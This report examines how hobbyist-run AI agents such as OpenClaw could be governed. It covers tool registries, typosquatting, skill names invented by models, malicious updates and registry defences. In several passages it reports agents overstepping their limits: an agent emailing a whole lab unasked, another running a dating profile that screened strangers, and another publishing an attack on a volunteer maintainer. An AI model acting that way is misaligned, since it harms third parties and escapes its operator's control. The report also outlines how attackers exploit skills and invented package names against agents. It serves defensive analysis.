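# Governing autonomous agents built and deployed by individual hobbyists

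## What a hobbyist's agent is made of, and who could check it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out many steps using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, with little or no approval of each step. Companies sell agents as products, but since late 2025 many individuals have assembled their own from free software and left them running at home or on rented machines. An agent's operator is the person who sets it up, supplies its accounts and keys, and leaves it running. A hobbyist is an operator, or an author of tools for agents, who acts on their own behalf and without review by any organisation.

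No employer or security team checks a hobbyist's agent before it starts work, but nearly all such agents depend on a few outside parties, such as the catalogues that supply their tools and the companies that supply their language models. Those parties could build in protections that every operator gets by default. The central question in governing hobbyist agents is how much safer such protections can make operators and the people their agents deal with.

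The best-known software for hobbyist agents is OpenClaw, a framework that connects a model to tools, memory, schedules and messaging apps. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began it as a weekend project in November 2025. DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Unleashed* lists its earlier names as WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), an essay from the United Nations University's UNU Campus Computing Centre, reports that Steinberger gave up "Clawdbot" under trademark pressure. He settled on "OpenClaw" on 30 January 2026. According to Catalaize's newsletter article *OpenClaw*, cryptocurrency scammers seized the abandoned Clawdbot names within seconds during the changeover and used them to promote a token.

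Steinberger's move to OpenAI became public on 15 February (Fortune, 2026). By the middle of the year, a non-profit called the OpenClaw Foundation had taken over stewardship of the project. OpenAI was one of the foundation's major donors, and Steinberger still made the technical decisions. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August, built by 933 contributors who had set out to simplify installation (Rudolph, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, 2026).

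### From installation to the first unattended action

An operator who wants a personal assistant on a spare computer at home can download OpenClaw and start its setup program with one typed command. The whole process takes about five minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Getting started*.

The setup program first looks for a model. Most models run on the machines of a model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that sells access to them. The program therefore searches the computer for an existing login or an API key (a secret string that identifies a paying account) and tests it with a real request. In the September 2026 version, a new installation with an OpenAI key uses GPT-6 Astra by default. An operator with strong enough hardware can instead run an open model at home, without a provider.

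The framework's core is a long-running program, the Gateway, which carries messages between the operator, the model and the tools. During setup, the operator can choose to keep the Gateway running in the background, which is the default, so the agent keeps working after the operator closes the window. The quick setup route also gives the agent "full access", according to OpenClaw's *CLI setup reference*.

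By now the computer stores the model key, and it will soon store a token or password for each account the operator connects. The operator usually connects a messaging channel early on, to write to the agent from a phone. Telegram is the fastest to set up and needs only a bot token.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches the agent a particular job. The operator can install one from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue. OpenClaw's *Skills* advises operators to "treat third-party skills as untrusted code" and to read them before enabling them. The operator can also use a short command to add MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol.

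The last component is the schedule. Setup creates one job, "Proactive check", which OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes in detail. Such jobs have replaced the HEARTBEAT.md file mentioned in older accounts of OpenClaw. Every 30 minutes, unless the provider supplies another interval, the Gateway waits for a pause in other work and sends the model a prompt in the agent's main conversation. The model can then use any tool the operator has left available, for instance to read the inbox or run a command. If something needs attention, the operator gets a private message; otherwise the model returns a "no reply" code and the operator sees nothing. The job doesn't run if the operator has deliberately left the checklist empty, but it does run if no checklist exists. An agent can therefore take its first unattended action half an hour after installation, before its operator has written anything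 about what it should look for.

Renting a server changes little in this sequence. The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, put its OpenClaw agents on virtual machines from the hosting company Fly.io. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* records that the agents had no email, so they installed a program that connects to Proton Mail, configured it and began sending. One agent, Mira, emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. These accounts are only anecdotes, taken from introductions that the agents or their collaborators wrote. They still show that the list of an agent's parts is open-ended, because an agent with a command line can install new ones.

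### Package registries and their three old problems

The installation command downloads OpenClaw from npm, a public catalogue of JavaScript libraries. Most modern software uses code from package registries like npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI. Tool registries such as ClawHub and the official MCP Registry serve the same purpose for agents. ClawHub alone offered more than 13,700 skills by March 2026, according to the UNU Campus Computing Centre.

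Package registries have long struggled with three problems. In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a harmful package under a name similar to a trusted one, so that people who mistype or misremember the name can install it by mistake. In maintainer compromise, an attacker gains the ability to publish as a maintainer, someone trusted to release new versions, and everyone who updates receives the attacker's code under the correct name. Dependency sprawl can happen without an attacker. Each package brings in others, which bring in more, until nobody has reviewed most of the code that runs.

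All three apply to the home assistant. Its operator typed a name, accepted whatever version was newest that day, and got a lot of other people's code with it. OpenClaw's maintainers face this difficulty too. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the project's chief architect, Vincent Koc, said recent attacks had pushed the team to review its dependencies and cut down the core ones.

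### How many people run such agents

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people run OpenClaw. The firmest numbers come from GitHub, which hosts its code and automatically tallies stars (bookmarks) and forks (copies of the code). By 26 August 2026, OpenClaw had about 81,000 forks and 388,000 stars, up from 247,000 stars in March. But anyone can star the project with one click without installing it, and an operator can run it without ever visiting GitHub.

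OpenClaw's mid-2026 announcement of its foundation gives a far larger number, 4.5 million "new claws being born every week", but doesn't define a claw or explain how the number was calculated. That rate would produce about 230 million agents in a year, which is hard to believe as a count of people. One operator can create many agents, and automated software tests can create installations with no operator at all. According to OpenClaw's documentation on usage data, its statistics exclude these tests because they would outnumber real operators "by orders of magnitude".

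The project would struggle to produce a better figure. Each installation normally checks for the latest version once a day, but the request carries no identifier, so ten requests might come from ten machines or from one machine on ten days. The developers have written a counter for installations but, according to OpenClaw's description of the service, have not switched it on. Even if they did, it would count installations rather than people.

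Other figures have the same weakness. *Agents Unleashed* reported millions of installations within days of the surge of interest in late January 2026, and a rush to buy Mac minis among hobbyists who wanted a separate machine for their agents. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened the same month, grew to more than 1.5 million agent accounts, as O'Reilly noted, but one person can register any number of them. Hundreds of thousands of people are plainly interested, but the number who keep an agent running from week to week could be well below or well above that. Without a count of operators, nobody can turn a list of incidents into a rate.

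### What an organisation's review would add

An employee who wanted the same assistant at work would normally need someone else to approve its tools. In the coding agent of the French company Mistral, for example, an administrator can block MCP servers altogether, and the program then refuses to add or load any, as Mistral's *MCP servers* explains. A hobbyist is their own administrator and can approve a tool as soon as they want it.

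The employer would also limit what the agent could access. OpenClaw's security guidance for agents shared by a company team recommends a dedicated machine and dedicated accounts, with no login to anyone's personal Apple or Google account. A hobbyist could follow the same advice, but a personal assistant is useful largely because it can access the operator's own mail and calendar.

Hobbyists lose less when it comes to logs. OpenClaw keeps transcripts of the agent's sessions on the operator's disk, but a hobbyist has no second person whose job is to read them. Hobbyists also have no security team to call when something breaks, as a company does. OpenClaw's operators have support pages, a community forum and a diagnostic command with an option to pass its findings to another AI agent. One maintainer warned on Discord that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone unable to use a command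 line, but the foundation takes pride in the many users who had never written a line of code.

Organisations do not always review agents well either. *Eight Weeks from Side Project to Enterprise Security Problem*, from a UT Austin IT newsletter, asked whether the university was ready to govern such agents. *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (AI Frontiers, April 2025) reported on an index of 67 agents, most of them from companies. Fewer than a fifth of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than a tenth reported outside safety evaluations. The article recommended that governance focus first on the United States, where two thirds of the developers were based, and take account of the incentives of the companies driving the field. Seven months later, one man's weekend project put an agent within reach of any household. Governments can, however, direct rules at an organisation.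 When the Chinese government moved in March 2026 to restrict OpenClaw in state agencies and state-owned enterprises, it could give instructions to the employers.

### Five places where a check could sit

For hobbyists, the nearest substitutes for an employer are the parties whose software and services their agents already use. These include the tool registry, the framework, the model provider, the hosting platform (whose machines an agent may run on) and the receiving platform (a site where the agent acts, such as GitHub or a social network).

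| Control point | What is visible there | What it can refuse | Where it has no hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool registry | Published files and the publisher's account | To list a tool or allow its download | Tools from elsewhere, or ones the agent writes itself |
| Agent framework | Each tool call before it runs | To run the call, or to run it without approval | Operators who change the settings or the code |
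| Hosting platform | The paying customer, the machine's load and its network traffic | To run the machine or expose it to the internet | Agents on home computers |
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and the model's replies | To answer a request or serve an account | Models on the operator's own hardware |
| Receiving platform | What an account does on the site | A post, a message or the account itself | Anything the agent does elsewhere |

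Some of these refusals already happen. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that its scanners flag as malicious, although Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that the scanners had missed between February and May 2026. On the receiving side, OpenClaw's maintainers had to deal with contributors who had several hundred proposed code changes open at once, produced by what Josh Lehman, one of the maintainers, called "automated software factories". GitHub could see how many changes were open but not what the operators had told their agents to do.

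AI Frontiers describes three functions that researchers want from governance infrastructure: attributing actions to particular agents, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and addressing harm. Information about an agent is split across the services and software it uses. A model provider can tie a request to a paying account but may never learn what came of it. A receiving platform can see the harmful post but may know nothing about the person behind the account. The framework is closest to the action, but it may capture little of what a script does once a command has started it.

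### Defaults, and three kinds of operator

Any of the five parties can make a protection an opt-in feature, a safety default or a mandate. A phone's screen lock is an opt-in feature if it stays off until the owner turns it on. If the phone comes with the lock on and the owner can turn it off, the lock is a safety default, a protective setting that applies unless someone deliberately changes it. If the phone will not work without a lock, the lock is a mandate. OpenClaw uses the first two approaches in handling usage data. Its daily version check is on by default, while statistics about which features an operator uses are opt-in. The operator can change both settings, which a mandate would not allow.

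How much a default can achieve depends on what the operator wants. Sometimes the operator is the victim of a bad tool and has good reason to keep a default that would stop it. Researchers at Cisco, for example, demonstrated a third-party skill that sent data out without the user's knowledge.

In other cases, a well-meaning operator's agent harms or bothers somebody else. Mira's emails to the lab are a mild example. The UNU Campus Computing Centre describes a man who discovered that his agent had set up a dating profile for him and was screening matches, who were strangers and had not agreed to this. Such an operator would probably accept a limit that was already in place, but feels less of the harm and so has less reason to look for one. Limits can also be inconvenient, and users complained when OpenClaw's maintainers tightened those on an agent's workspace.

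An operator who intends harm, such as fraud, can remove a safety default in minutes, because OpenClaw's licence lets anyone alter the code. The useful refusals against such an operator come from outside their machine, from the model provider, the host or the receiving platform, and these refusals have to be mandatory.

People affected by an agent often cannot tell what kind of operator is behind it. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, and he had no easy way to find out whether anyone had wanted it to.

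## Misleading names in tool registries

People who install a tool by name get whatever files its publisher has put under that name. They rarely check anything else, and if they recognise the name, they assume they know where the files came from. An agent has little more information when it chooses a skill. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent first loads only a skill's name and description, and reads the full instructions after it has chosen the skill. If the agent asks its operator to approve the installation, the request often shows only the name.

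Names are also easy to register. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. ClawHub accepts publishers whose accounts are a week old.

### Typosquatting on npm and PyPI

Attackers were exploiting misspelled names long before anyone installed skills. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) gives the example of "loadsh", which impersonates the popular JavaScript library lodash. It also describes combosquatting, in which the attacker reorders the words of a real name. In one experiment it cites, a researcher uploaded packages with misspelled names to several registries, including PyPI, and recorded about 45,000 downloads over several months. Automated mirrors add to download counts, so the number of people who made the mistake was probably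 lower.

*Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) searched npm for similar names and found 326,000 pairs. The researchers narrowed these to the 27,000 pairs in which both names had at least ten characters and examined 100 of them by hand. One publisher had copied technical details from the package agario-client to pass off a different package as the original. The researchers concluded that software might struggle to tell such attacks from innocent similarities.

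People who set up agents also often get names slightly wrong. The security company UpGuard examined 18,000 public settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found many variant spellings of MCP server names. Most differed only in capitalization. Some had the character changes typical of typosquatting, though a misspelling in a settings file is not itself an attack.

### What a spelling filter would catch

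A registry could compare each new name with the existing ones and reject any that are too similar. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions that turns one name into another. For example, "weahter-api" has a distance of two from "weather-api", because the "h" and the "t" must each be replaced. Some versions count a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit, which makes the distance one.

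A registry that used the ordinary measure would need a limit of two to catch this impostor. The same limit would give poor results elsewhere:

| New name | Existing name | Edit distance | Effect of a limit of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| weahter-api | weather-api | 2 | Blocks an impostor |
| yq | jq | 1 | Blocks an honest tool |
| @openclaw/weather-api, from a stranger | weather-api | 10 | Lets a false publisher prefix through |

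A rule that rejects any name within two edits of an existing one would not allow both jq and yq, which are legitimate tools for different data formats. All two-letter names are within two edits of each other, so the rule would allow only one in the whole registry. The 2019 npm study called attempts to find typosquatting among short names by comparison alone "bound to be fruitless".

Large registries make the problem worse. npm has about 4.2 million names and PyPI 857,000, so a made-up name is often similar to a real one. Churilov compared 104 non-existent package names with the registries' lists and found that 81 were within two edits of a real name, including 54 within one.

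Counting a swap of adjacent letters as one edit would let a registry lower its limit to one and still catch "weahter-api", but it would also keep blocking yq. A more workable rule would apply only to long names that resemble popular tools, and would hold an upload for review instead of refusing it. It would still miss the stranger's "@openclaw/weather-api", because that name contains no misspelling.

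### False publisher prefixes and the ClawHub case

The part of a package name before the slash, such as "@openclaw", is a scope, which identifies the person or organisation that published the package. In scope squatting, an attacker publishes under a scope that belongs to someone else. npm prevents this automatically by allowing only an organisation's members to publish under its scope.

ClawHub had the same rule in its publishing guidelines but did not enforce it consistently, according to an account carried by HEAL Security. In June 2026, Manifold Security found 23 plugins under the scopes @openclaw and @clawhub that belonged to unrelated accounts. At the time, 557 of the 1,508 plugins in the catalogue had an owner's prefix. The plugins could run code on the operator's machine. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* reports that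 Ax Sharma, Manifold's head of research, treated an official-looking scope as a risk even when the code behind it isn't malicious.

Manifold reported the problem on 17 June. By 19 June, ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins and added a formal process for disputing the use of a name. OpenClaw's *Namespace claims* lists the evidence that staff accept, including control of a domain, ownership of the same scope on npm or PyPI, and a trademark. A project's public history on GitHub also counts, so a hobbyist can make a claim without a trademark.

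The quick response limited the damage, but a dispute process only helps once somebody has noticed the impostor. The squatted scopes were OpenClaw's and ClawHub's own, yet an outside company had to report them. The same documentation requires a scoped plugin to come from the matching owner. ClawHub already had such a rule before June, so its value depends on whether the software now rejects every upload that breaks it.

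A spelling filter also can't stop dependency confusion, an attack that the researcher Alex Birsan made public in 2021. A company may use a private package whose name exists only on its internal systems. If an attacker learns that name and registers it on a public registry, the company's installation software may fetch the public package instead, without warning. Few hobbyists keep a private registry, so this attack mainly threatens companies.

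### Names that language models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent, then register one of them, so that the next person who follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. Researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released up to mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

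Churilov ran the same prompts through five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the results against the live registries. The rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, so the best model did no better than the best one from 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, did about as well as the commercial ones.

Small open models still invent package names much more often, which matters to hobbyists who run a model on their own hardware. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a small DeepSeek coding model invented 39.2% of the packages it named. Larger models in the same families had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than the smaller ones.

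How often this happens in everyday coding is less certain. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) gave six models 189 realistic Python tasks and found almost no invented packages. The researchers added 100 prompts designed to provoke the error, some of which asked for made-up libraries by name, to get enough cases to study. Churilov's results also varied with the prompts, as questions written by a language model led to more invented names than real questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

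Attackers have registered few of these names. Of 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 had an owner about six months later, and one of those had carried malware. Researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the others. Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Skills may be a bigger problem. Yuan and colleagues sent 15,000 requests for skills to 12 combinations of models and agent software, then searched the registries and GitHub for every name they returned. Depending on the combination, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the names did not exist, with 25.5% for OpenClaw running GPT-5.4-mini.

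Yuan and colleagues compared their results with the package figures and concluded that skills fare worse, but the two measures differ. They counted each distinct skill name once, while Spracklen's group and Churilov counted every mention of a package. A real skill recommended a hundred times therefore counted the same as an invented one that appeared once. Most of the models they tested had also finished training before the skill format came out in December 2025. Newer models, such as the GPT-6 Astra that OpenClaw now uses by default, may do better.

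Searching the web did not solve the problem, because many invented names were ordinary descriptions of a task. A search returned plenty of relevant results without showing that any skill had that name. Assistants can also look up the wrong name for a real skill. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that when OpenClaw assistants were asked for certain skills by their displayed names, they mostly chose unregistered names. OpenClaw closed the report of this finding as out of scope.

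Yuan and colleagues tested several defences. A spelling filter would catch only 9.3% of the invented names, because half of them were six or more edits away from any real skill's name. When the researchers asked models whether a given skill existed, the answers were about as accurate as random guessing.

The best defence was a lookup that gave the model the names of ten real skills that seemed relevant to each request and told it to choose only from those. Across four open models, the average share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. The average share of correct answers rose from about 10% to about 14%, although the lookup helped the two weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as severe because even the best model named the right skill only 16% of the time with the lookup, but the models were already poor at this without it. An agent framework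 that made such a lookup its default would therefore lose little accuracy.

A lookup only rules out names that nobody has registered. Once an attacker publishes a skill under an invented name, it appears in the catalogue like any other. Yuan and colleagues suggest that registries reserve the names that models invent most often, but 92.8% of the invented names each appeared in only one of the 12 combinations, so no list would cover them all. The researchers therefore also want agents to install only from an index that verifies its entries.

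### How the MCP Registry ties a name to its owner

The official MCP Registry verifies who controls a name before it lists a server. It stores descriptions of servers and the addresses where their code can be found, but not the code itself. Suppose a hobbyist called Alice has written a weather server and wants to list it. The procedure, set out in the MCP Registry's authentication guide and in MCP Registry's *Package Types*, has four steps:

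1. Alice publishes her code on npm. In the file that describes the package, she adds a field with the server's full name, "io.github.alice/weather-server".
2. She starts the registry's publishing program and logs in through GitHub. The registry now lets her use names that begin with "io.github.alice/", her namespace.
3. She submits a short file with the server's name, its version and the location of the npm package.
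4. The registry checks that the name belongs to her namespace and that the npm package contains the same name.

A company that owns example.com can use names beginning with "com.example/" instead. It proves control by placing a cryptographic key in the domain's public DNS records or in a file on its website. For names based on a GitHub organisation, the publisher must be one of the organisation's owners. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could overwrite the organisation's servers.

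The fourth step prevents a stranger from listing Alice's package as their own, since only Alice can add the stranger's server name to it. The name appears in a PyPI package's introductory text or a container image's label. Until a fix in May 2026, the registry could accept a container image without completing this check, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026).

The registry applies weaker checks to two kinds of listing. For bundles downloaded from GitHub or GitLab, it requires only an address containing "mcp" and a digital fingerprint of the file, which the operator's software checks before installation. For servers that run on someone else's machine, the registry does not verify that the publisher controls the address. A server named "com.example/weather" could therefore direct users to a different domain, according to MCP Registry's *Remote servers*.

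A listing proves that its publisher controlled a GitHub account or a domain at the time of publication. This stops scope squatting, because only someone who controls example.com can publish under "com.example/". It would also stop a stranger from copying a company's private server name, if the name begins with the company's domain. But the check doesn't cover the publisher's intentions or the safety of the code, and an attacker who took over a publisher's GitHub account would pass it. The registry leaves code scanning to package registries and the marketplaces that reuse its data, though it removes malware it learns of.

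The check also does not prevent lookalike names. Someone could open a GitHub account called "a1ice", with a digit in place of the "l", and list a server under that name without breaking any rule. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* likewise concludes that typosquatting remains possible.

The MCP Registry seems to have dropped a plan to block misleadingly similar names. An early version of its FAQ described blocking names within a small edit distance of existing ones as either in place or coming soon. By March 2026 the FAQ no longer mentioned it. The registry's overview from May lists stricter rate limits, AI-based spam detection and community reporting as future possibilities, but does not mention similar names.

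Other software determines how much of this protection reaches an operator. The registry is designed for marketplaces to copy its listings and for agents to use those marketplaces. If a marketplace shows only "Weather Server" and hides the verified part of the name, the operator cannot tell Alice's server from a1ice's.

### Whether domain checks favour companies

Checking domains could create two classes of author, because most companies already have a domain, while a hobbyist may have to buy one and learn to edit its DNS records. *MCP Registry*, an unofficial guide from modelcontextprotocol.info, recommends domain names for companies and GitHub names for individual developers.

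Hobbyists can get listed easily enough, because a GitHub account is free and the registry always grants its holder a personal namespace. In November 2026, organisations had more trouble than individuals, because they could not get their namespace through the ordinary GitHub login and had to publish by another route.

Hobbyists are at a disadvantage because an operator may recognise a well-known company's domain in a tool's name, but won't recognise "io.github.alice" without having heard of Alice. Marketplaces could worsen this disadvantage by ranking tools named after a publisher's own domain higher, or by giving only those tools a "verified" badge. Such a badge would mislead operators, because an attacker can buy a domain too.

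Alice has a better reason to buy a domain if she runs the server herself and offers it over the internet. With a GitHub name alone, she cannot show that the server's address is hers. The registry recommends a domain name in that case, which requires a yearly fee. Marketplaces could help authors who don't want to pay by showing how long an account has existed and what else it has published.

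## Hijacked maintainer accounts and malicious updates

An operator can install the right tool and still receive harmful code in a later update, which checking who owns the tool's name does not catch. OpenClaw has one command that updates every installed skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an operator approves a skill only once, after which it keeps its permission to read files, download code and open network connections. A harmful update can therefore use the permissions that the operator granted to a harmless version.

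Malicious updates reach operators when an attacker steals a maintainer's account or access token, a maintainer hands the project to an attacker, or the author turns malicious.

### Stolen access: Shai-Hulud and axios

Maintainers who automate their releases often store a token, a secret string that lets a program publish without anyone logging in. Shai-Hulud, a worm (a self-copying program), spread through npm by stealing such secrets. Ampcus Cyber's *500+ npm Packages Poisoned in Shai-Hulud Worm Attack* dates the first compromises to the evening of 14 September 2025. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the worm searched an infected machine for credentials and sent them to the attacker. It then logged in to npm as the developer, added its code to that developer's other packages and published them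 as new versions. The security company Socket disclosed the attack on 15 September, according to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), but the worm still reached more than 500 packages.

Malicious skills can steal the same secrets. Li and colleagues cite a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected package-manager tokens and other credentials from developers' computers. So a malicious skill on a maintainer's computer can lead to a malicious update of an unrelated package.

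The attack on axios, a JavaScript library with about 100 million downloads a week, took more preparation. Solar Designer's mailing-list post *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) reproduces lead maintainer Jason Saayman's account. For about two weeks, the attackers posed as the founder of a real company. They invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the machine.

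At 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026, the attackers published a version of axios with a malicious dependency, followed by a second about 40 minutes later. Users began reporting the problem around 01:00, and the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another collaborator alerted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15.

The malicious update did damage within three hours. The security company Huntress saw the first infection after 89 seconds and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers, according to VentureBeat (2026). Automated software evidently installed the new version before anyone could have read about it.

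### Trusted people who publish malware: event-stream and postmark-mcp

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, an npm package with more than a million downloads a week. In 2018, he no longer used it and gave publishing rights to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. In September, the new maintainer added a small dependency. In October, that dependency gained code for stealing bitcoin from users of Copay, a wallet app. The code activated only in Copay, which helped to hide it. Programmers uncovered it in late November, about seven weeks after it appeared.

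The original developer of postmark-mcp added malicious code to his own package. His MCP server let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, and its first 15 versions on npm did only that. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address he controlled. The security company Koi noticed the change with its scanning software and published its findings eight days after the release. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm, but the copies already on people's machines kept working.

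Koi guessed that the server was exposing mail from about 300 organisations, based on a figure of 1,500 downloads a week and assuming that a fifth were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads before the removal at just over 1,643, so the number of victims may have been much smaller.

The package's name was also misleading, because Postmark had never published its own MCP server on npm. Postmark says the author impersonated the company and built up trust before adding the backdoor. Koi left open the possibility that he was honest at first and changed his mind, and an operator deciding whether to install version 1.0.15 could not have known which account was correct.

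### Five protections, and the routes they block

Registries have added protections at several points between a maintainer's login and an operator's installation. Most of them deal only with stolen access.

| Protection | What it can block | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Theft of a password | Mandatory for high-impact npm packages and all PyPI publishers |
| Trusted publishing | Theft of a long-lived token | Opt-in |
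| 72-hour account hold | Some takeovers of an account | Mandatory on npm after certain changes |
| Staged publishing | A stolen token or hijacked build system | Opt-in on npm, but the default with trusted publishing |
| Cooldown before installation | All three routes, if someone detects the malware in time | Default in some installation tools, opt-in in npm |

#### Two-factor login

Two-factor login requires a maintainer to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a physical key, as well as a password. npm, which GitHub owns, made this mandatory in stages, starting in February 2022 with the maintainers of the 100 most popular packages. That November, it extended the rule to every package with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 packages depending on it (GitHub, *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA*, 2022). PyPI has required two-factor login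 from every publishing account since 1 January 2024, according to the blogger Stéphane Robert.

Few npm users chose to adopt two-factor login, and only about 6% had it in May 2022. A mandate gets nearly everyone it covers to adopt it, because those who refuse can no longer publish.

The mandates did not end account theft, because attackers bypassed the login. Saayman used two-factor login, but the attackers controlled the computer where he was already logged in. Shai-Hulud used stored tokens, so npm has been restricting tokens as well. In December 2025, it revoked all "classic" tokens and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days, as GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) explains. Publishers can still create tokens that skip the second factor, but since July 2026 these can no longer add maintainers or create more tokens. GitHub's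 *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) sets January 2027 as the target for ending direct publishing with them.

A hobbyist who automates releases with tokens must replace them about four times a year, and one who publishes from a home computer must log in again every two hours. Most hobbyists do this work in their spare time, while companies can assign it to paid staff.

#### Trusted publishing

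Trusted publishing removes the need to store a token. Suppose Alice, the hobbyist with the weather server, releases it through GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build scripts. She tells npm which code repository and script may publish her package. When the script runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived credential that identifies the repository and script. npm accepts the package if the credential matches Alice's settings. A thief who searches her computer finds no publishing token, and a credential from an earlier release no longer works.

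npm introduced the method in July 2025, two years after PyPI. It only works with certain build services, and authors cannot use it for a package's first release, as Socket points out. By default, it also attaches provenance, a signed record of where and how the package was built. This record says nothing about intentions, so an author like postmark-mcp's could obtain one for a harmful version.

Reports differ on whether axios already used trusted publishing. Matteo Collina, a JavaScript maintainer whom the same attackers approached, writes as though it had not. In *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), he argues that trusted publishing would have given the malicious version a valid signature, because the attackers were acting through Saayman's own sessions. A post on the blog monkfrom.earth reports that recent genuine releases had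 used trusted publishing, and that the malicious one stood out because it had no provenance.

Because trusted publishing is optional, it could not have stopped an attacker from publishing a release by another method. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* reports that, according to a contributor, npm had no setting to refuse such releases. crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, does have one.

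#### The 72-hour hold

The axios attackers changed the email address on Saayman's account before they published the malicious updates. Since June 2026, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after such a change and sent an alert to the old address. Using a recovery code, the backup for a lost phone or key, has the same effect. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) reports that recent attackers had changed an account's email address, created a new token and then published a malicious release.

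The hold would have stopped the axios attack as it was carried out. But the attackers could have skipped the email change and published from Saayman's existing session, though he might then have received npm's messages and reacted sooner.

In September, npm extended its publishing hold after recovery-code logins to all accounts, but it did not extend the hold after email changes. A volunteer who loses a phone and logs in with a recovery code therefore cannot publish for three days, even to fix a security flaw.

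#### Staged publishing

With npm's staged publishing, an agent or build script can prepare a release and upload it to a queue, but nobody can install it until a human maintainer approves it with a second factor. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends combining the queue with trusted publishing, so that npm rejects direct publishing from the build script. Since September 2026, trusted publishing has used the queue by default, and maintainers have had to wait for a malware scan to finish before approving a release.

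An attacker who controls the maintainer's computer may be able to approve a release from it, unless the second factor is a separate device that needs a physical touch. Collina therefore wants a second maintainer to approve each release of the most widely used packages, which he believes would have stopped the axios attack. If Tarr had stayed on as a second approver at event-stream, he would at least have had a chance to question the new dependency. Collina's proposal would not apply to most hobbyists' tools, though, which have only one maintainer.

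### What a three-day wait would achieve

A cooldown makes installation software ignore any version younger than a set age. The popular npm alternative pnpm has applied a 24-hour cooldown by default since April 2026. npm added an equivalent setting in February, but it is off by default, which Robert says "amounts to not existing" for most projects. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, has applied a three-day cooldown by default since July.

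Suppose 10,000 operators use the same tool, and 1,000 of them install its newest version each day for ten days. The following table shows what would happen to 100 malicious updates under an invented detection curve. None of the figures come from real attacks.

| Time until the registry removes the update | Number of updates | Installers hit per update, no wait | Installers hit per update, three-day wait |
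|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 60 | 500 | 0 |
| 2 days | 20 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 8 days | 10 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 30 days | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The wait cuts the average malicious update's reach from 2,500 installers to 1,500. It completely stops 80 of the 100 attacks but spares only 40% of the victims, because most victims come from the attacks that go unnoticed longest.

A three-day wait before installing new package versions would have helped more in some real cases than in others. It would have protected everyone from the malicious axios versions, which were available for three hours. Collina notes that even OpenAI's build system downloaded one of them, and that a minimum age for new packages could have prevented this. The wait would only have shortened the exposure to postmark-mcp, which went undetected for eight days, and would have made almost no difference with event-stream.

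Waiting also delays repairs. Suppose the next update fixes a serious flaw, and attackers break into 1% (also an invented figure) of the unrepaired machines each day. Waiting three more days would let them break into the machines of about 300 more of the 10,000 operators. At these rates, the wait would do more harm than good if the tool had more than about three urgent fixes for every malicious update.

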